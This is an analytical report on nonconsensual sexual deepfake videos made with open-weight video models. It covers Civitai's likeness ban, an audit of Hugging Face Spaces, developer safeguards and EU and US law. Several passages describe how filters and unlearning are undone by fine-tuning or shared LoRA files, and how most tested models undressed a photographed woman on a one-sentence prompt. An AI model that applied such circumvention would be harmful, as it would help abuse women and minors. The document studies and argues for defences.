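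The ban was therefore worthwhile, mostly for women well known enough that strangers had built models of them. It ended easy public access to tens of thousands of likeness LoRAs on the site where most people looked for them. It did much less to prevent sexual videos, because image-to-video generation doesn't require a likeness LoRA and sexual adaptations of Wan were still on Civitai months later. A private person whose ex-partner had her picture was hardly better protected in June 2025 than in April.

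Civitai has kept the policy, as far as research published in 2026 shows. Medeiros and colleagues treat it as current and cite it as evidence that a host can act effectively. Enforcement is less certain. Ghosh and colleagues found that paid requests involving real people, including sexual ones, were still on the site when they wrote, long after Civitai had banned them, but they do not say whether these were new requests or old pages left up.

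### Hugging Face's browser tools

By 2026 the concern about Hugging Face had shifted from downloadable files to tools that people can use on the site. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", small applications that run a model in the browser. A visitor doesn't need to install anything or know what a LoRA is. The Paris-based group AI Forensics audited Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report published on 28 July.

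The auditors first used a language model to search the source code of popular Spaces that generate images or video for any attempt at moderation. Only 3% of the Spaces checked their output, and none checked the user's text or picture. The method could miss filters inside the underlying model or on another company's server, so the 3% covers only Spaces whose developers had added their own check.

Bouchaud and Semenzin then tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces. They prompted each model, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven of the nine models did so. Nobody has published a similar test of the video Spaces, though the code review found the same checks missing from both kinds of Space.

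Last, the auditors put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests. They classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, the target was a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, which again suggests that a ban on celebrity models would cover only a small share of requests. The auditors could not tell how many of the other people were real rather than AI-generated.

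The auditors consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. I am less sure. People whose requests fail elsewhere may try every new tool they find, and someone who gets an error message may rephrase and try again. The auditors deliberately recorded nothing that would identify users, so they can't rule out that a few persistent people sent many of the requests. The experiment shows that such requests reach an ordinary-looking image editor within days, but it doesn't measure their share across Hugging Face as a whole.

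Two days after the audit came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites WIRED's report of the company's response. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried, what exactly had prevented it, and how many offending Spaces it had found and removed. She asked for answers by 20 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the company gave any.

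The technical objection has some force, because Spaces are programs written by many different people and handle text and pictures in different ways, so one filter would not fit them all. But Hugging Face can find out which Spaces will undress people in photographs by testing them, without inspecting every request. On 5 August AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project page for the audit, announced a prototype that does this automatically and said it had already identified Spaces capable of producing such images. Such tests will make mistakes, and with so many Spaces even a low error rate would leave moderators with a lot to check. They could start with the most popular image and video tools, which the auditors had been able to list in a day.

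## Whether developers should release video model weights, and on what conditions

Moderators at Hugging Face or Civitai can act only on models that someone has already uploaded. Before that, the companies that train the base models decide whether to publish the weights and what to do to the models before release. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual footage, adds no adequate safeguards after training, and publishes the weights. They do not want open release to end. They accept that open models spread power more widely and help outside researchers study safety, and they think powerful open models are probably inevitable.

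Defenders of openness put more weight on its benefits. In two 2024 papers, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues stress research and competition. They ask critics to show marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

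The marginal risk of releasing a video model's weights depends on which tools are already available. In early 2025 these included face-swapping apps, image "nudifiers" and poorly filtered video services. Wan still added to the risk because it was a free generator that nobody could restrict after its release, and a year later it appears to have been used to make most of the videos on the 4chan board. The next open model has to be compared with Wan, so its marginal risk is smaller. A series of developers could each justify a release by pointing to the previous one, even if the releases together made abuse much easier.

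The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has warned against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by other people, Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. The group fears that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weaker one against Kamachee and colleagues, who ask for precautions against one kind of misuse that had been obvious since people started doing the same thing with image models in 2022.

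### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Users can switch off an external filter, so a useful safeguard has to be part of the model itself. The simplest is to filter sexual material out of the training data. Someone would then have to fine-tune the model to depict sex, which takes data, skill and computing power.

Developers can also try "machine unlearning", further training meant to suppress an ability the model already has. With most current methods, a short round of fine-tuning can bring the ability back. Kamachee and colleagues cite a newer method, by Abdalla and colleagues, that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while leaving the model able to learn harmless material. Researchers have done most of this work on image models, but the techniques should also work on video models.

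Filtering and unlearning can be undone by one person for everyone else. Once someone has restored a model's ability to generate sexual content and saved the change as a LoRA, a small add-on file, others can download it. These safeguards therefore mainly delay the first good sexual adaptation and make it more expensive to produce. They work better if model-sharing sites refuse to host it.

Testing can't stop users from retraining an open model to make sexual videos, but it would help a developer estimate how long that is likely to take. In an ordinary safety test, evaluators send a model requests and look at the results. This is reasonable for a hosted service, but users of an open model will modify it, so the developer needs to fine-tune the model on sexual content before release and see how little training it takes.

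The company can also release the model in stages. It might first offer the model as a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, then publish some of the network's layers, and only later publish all the weights. Until that last step, it can watch how people misuse the model and fix the problems it finds. Staged release would be harder for academics and small firms than for large companies, as Kamachee and colleagues concede, but Alibaba and Tencent have the money to do it.

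Few developers describe doing any of this. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten open video model families in their usage study, with these results:

| Measure | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 4 (Wan, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1), each in less than a paragraph |
| Unlearning or other safeguards added after training | 1 (Cosmos) |
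| Testing for sexual content | 1 (CogVideoX), in less than a paragraph |
| Testing after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Nonconsensual imagery in the licence | 5, including HunyuanVideo but not Wan |

The researchers read only English documents, and a company may do more than it reports. They also wrote to all the developers, but only the CogVideoX team replied, saying briefly that it had done some filtering and testing.

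Alibaba reported that it scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. It didn't give the cut-off or say how much footage the filter removed. Wan still became the most popular open model for sexual video, so the filter was probably weak, or fine-tuning easily made up for it. The other three model families with reported filtering had ratios below 1 on every measure in the usage study, but so did three of the six families whose documents don't mention filtering. The low ratios therefore aren't clear evidence that filtering works.

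### The Stable Diffusion 2.0 comparison

The main real-world evidence for filtering training data comes from an image model. Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on web images that included a lot of pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for three sexual terms and got at least 179,345 image results for version 1 and its derivatives and 128 for version 2, a ratio of 1,401 to 1. The true gap is probably larger, because the site stops counting at 100,000 results per search.

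Much of this gap exists because few people used version 2 for anything. The researchers counted 37,075 NSFW adapted models on Civitai for version 1 and 186 for version 2, a 199-fold difference. Version 1 had 0.49 NSFW models for every ordinary one, compared with 0.20 for version 2, which implies about 75,700 ordinary models for version 1 and 930 for version 2. By this rough estimate, version 1 had about 80 times as many ordinary models, but only about 2.5 times as many NSFW models per ordinary one.

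The 2.5 figure probably understates the filter's effect. Some people avoided version 2 because of the filter, including people who would also have used it for ordinary pictures. One Reddit user wrote that the community had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles, which a nudity filter doesn't explain. The true effect is between 2.5 and 1,401, and these data can't narrow it down much.

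They also don't show that the filter reduced abuse. People who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, and evidently they did. This is discouraging for developers, because companies often give models away to get people to build on them, and Stability AI's filtered model lost its audience to version 1. A company that filters alone may lose users in the same way and protect few people. This is a reason for a rule that binds all the large developers at once.

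### Whether it is too late

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguarding the next model would achieve little because Wan is already public. They reply that small obstacles stop many casual users even when determined ones get through. This matters more for nonconsensual sexual videos than for most crimes because many of the perpetrators are teenagers.

The main analogy used to argue for safeguards in open-weight video models is online piracy. Research found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The analogy is weak because a person who can't find a pirated film can rent it, but someone seeking a nonconsensual sexual video has no legal substitute. The research therefore can't show how many users would give up and how many would look elsewhere. It also concerns hiding material that already exists, so it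 supports moderation by model-sharing sites more than safeguards in new models. For moderation, Civitai's ban is more direct evidence that making access harder works.

A safer new model doesn't make Wan harder to get, so it helps only if people switch to newer models. Stable Diffusion's users stayed with the older version when version 2 came out, and 4chan users were still making images of celebrities with SDXL, a 2023 model, in early 2026. Video may be different, because clips are still only a few seconds long and users have more reason to upgrade. If so, each release without safeguards makes abusive videos somewhat better and easier to make, and a developer can still choose not to contribute the next improvement.

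Alibaba kept publishing weights after the press coverage of Wan 2.1. By October 2025, when Kamachee and colleagues selected their models, the Wan family on Hugging Face included Wan 2.2. This does not show whether Alibaba and Tencent still publish the weights of their newest video models, or their reasons.

### Grok and the limits of closed models

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent abuse if the operator tolerates it. xAI had deliberately allowed Grok to make sexual videos, and in late December 2025 users began using its image-editing feature on a large scale to sexualise photographs of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite an NBC News report that a deepfake researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. They call this the peak, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok averages about 11,400 an hour, so the two figures must differ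 in method or in what they include.

The episode also weakens the case against particular open models. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for Grok's video generator in November 2025, it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results, but its NSFW-to-SFW ratio was only 0.58, far below Wan's. A month later, Grok was at the centre of the largest known wave of this abuse. That wave involved edited pictures, not video, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that a model's popularity for sexual content in general is a poor guide to how much nonconsensual material people will make with it.

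Developers can prevent misuse much more effectively with closed models. OpenAI kept its 2022 image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered the training data, users' requests and the resulting images, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers got it to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to target individuals.

xAI could change Grok for all its users at once, a power Alibaba lacks over copies of Wan on other people's computers. xAI could switch off image editing, block requests to undress people, check the results and ban repeat offenders. NBC News reported in January that X, the social network where Grok operates, had limited some sexual deepfakes but that Grok would still make them. Regulators also had an obvious company to pursue. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission, the Irish data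 protection authority and two British regulators each opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexual images such as Grok's.

### What the law asks of developers

Much of the law, including the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, applies only after someone has made a video and posted it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require platforms to remove such material within 48 hours. The removal deadline doesn't establish whether British law also restricts the tools used to make it.

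Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue a provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make deepfakes if the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The law could apply directly to the developer of an open model. A court would have to decide what safeguards are reasonable for a company that can't see who uses its model, and Arkansas would have to enforce any judgment against Alibaba or Tencent in China.

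The EU has a more detailed rule, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act's list of banned practices in Article 5. The rule has applied since 2 December 2026 and concerns AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

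A provider (a company that puts a system on the EU market or into service) breaks the rule if it intends the system for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's explanatory notes, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently less likely. Examples include cleaning training data, teaching a model to refuse, and filtering results. Providers must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass a safeguard without significant technical changes. A removable filter like the one released with Stable Diffusion would probably fail this test.

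Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover systems banned under Article 5. But according to the explanatory notes, when people get around a safeguard, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. Presumably Alibaba would have to improve its official files but not fix copies it can't reach.

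It is still uncertain whether the ban covers the release of a base model like Wan. Much depends on whether loading someone else's LoRA is a "significant technical modification". Loading one changes how the model behaves, but the user only has to download a small file. If that counts as significant, a developer could lawfully publish a model that can make banned videos once the user adds the file. The Act also regulates AI systems, and weights do nothing until software runs them. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish internet-freedom blog, considers it far from obvious that distributing weights alone falls under the ban in the same way as offering a finished system. In October, Shultz and colleagues were still asking the EU to ensure that the rules covered misuse of open-weight models.

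People who adapt the models for abuse have a weaker defense. As Köver explains, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, has in effect made a new system and is liable for it. It is less clear how the test applies to model-sharing sites, because it has no separate category for them. Civitai looks more like a provider than like a site that only stores files, because it generates pictures for its visitors. Hugging Face's Spaces are harder to classify, because outside developers write the programs but visitors run them on Hugging Face.

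The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation isn't final. In its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission also lists the companies it has asked about the spread of nudification apps under a separate law on online platforms. The list includes only Apple, Google and Meta, not Hugging Face or Civitai.

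Alexandersson's claim that private individuals may no longer use AI for this purpose either seems too broad. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, the AI Act doesn't apply to the obligations of people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a video of an acquaintance at home and keeps it may therefore be outside the Act, though national criminal law may still apply.

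National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can also go to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small "nudify" company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, which is a modest deterrent if the business is profitable and the authorities are slow to find it.

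*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. Many of them can turn a photograph into an explicit video. Reporters tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person, and none rejected it because of its content. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only real people, but they seemed to rely mainly on users ticking a box to confirm consent. The EU's explanatory notes call for consent to be reliably collected and proven, which a tick from the person uploading the picture doesn't achieve. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, another open-weight model from Alibaba. The ban clearly applies to the people running those sites, but Alibaba's responsibility depends on how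 regulators and courts treat the release of weights.
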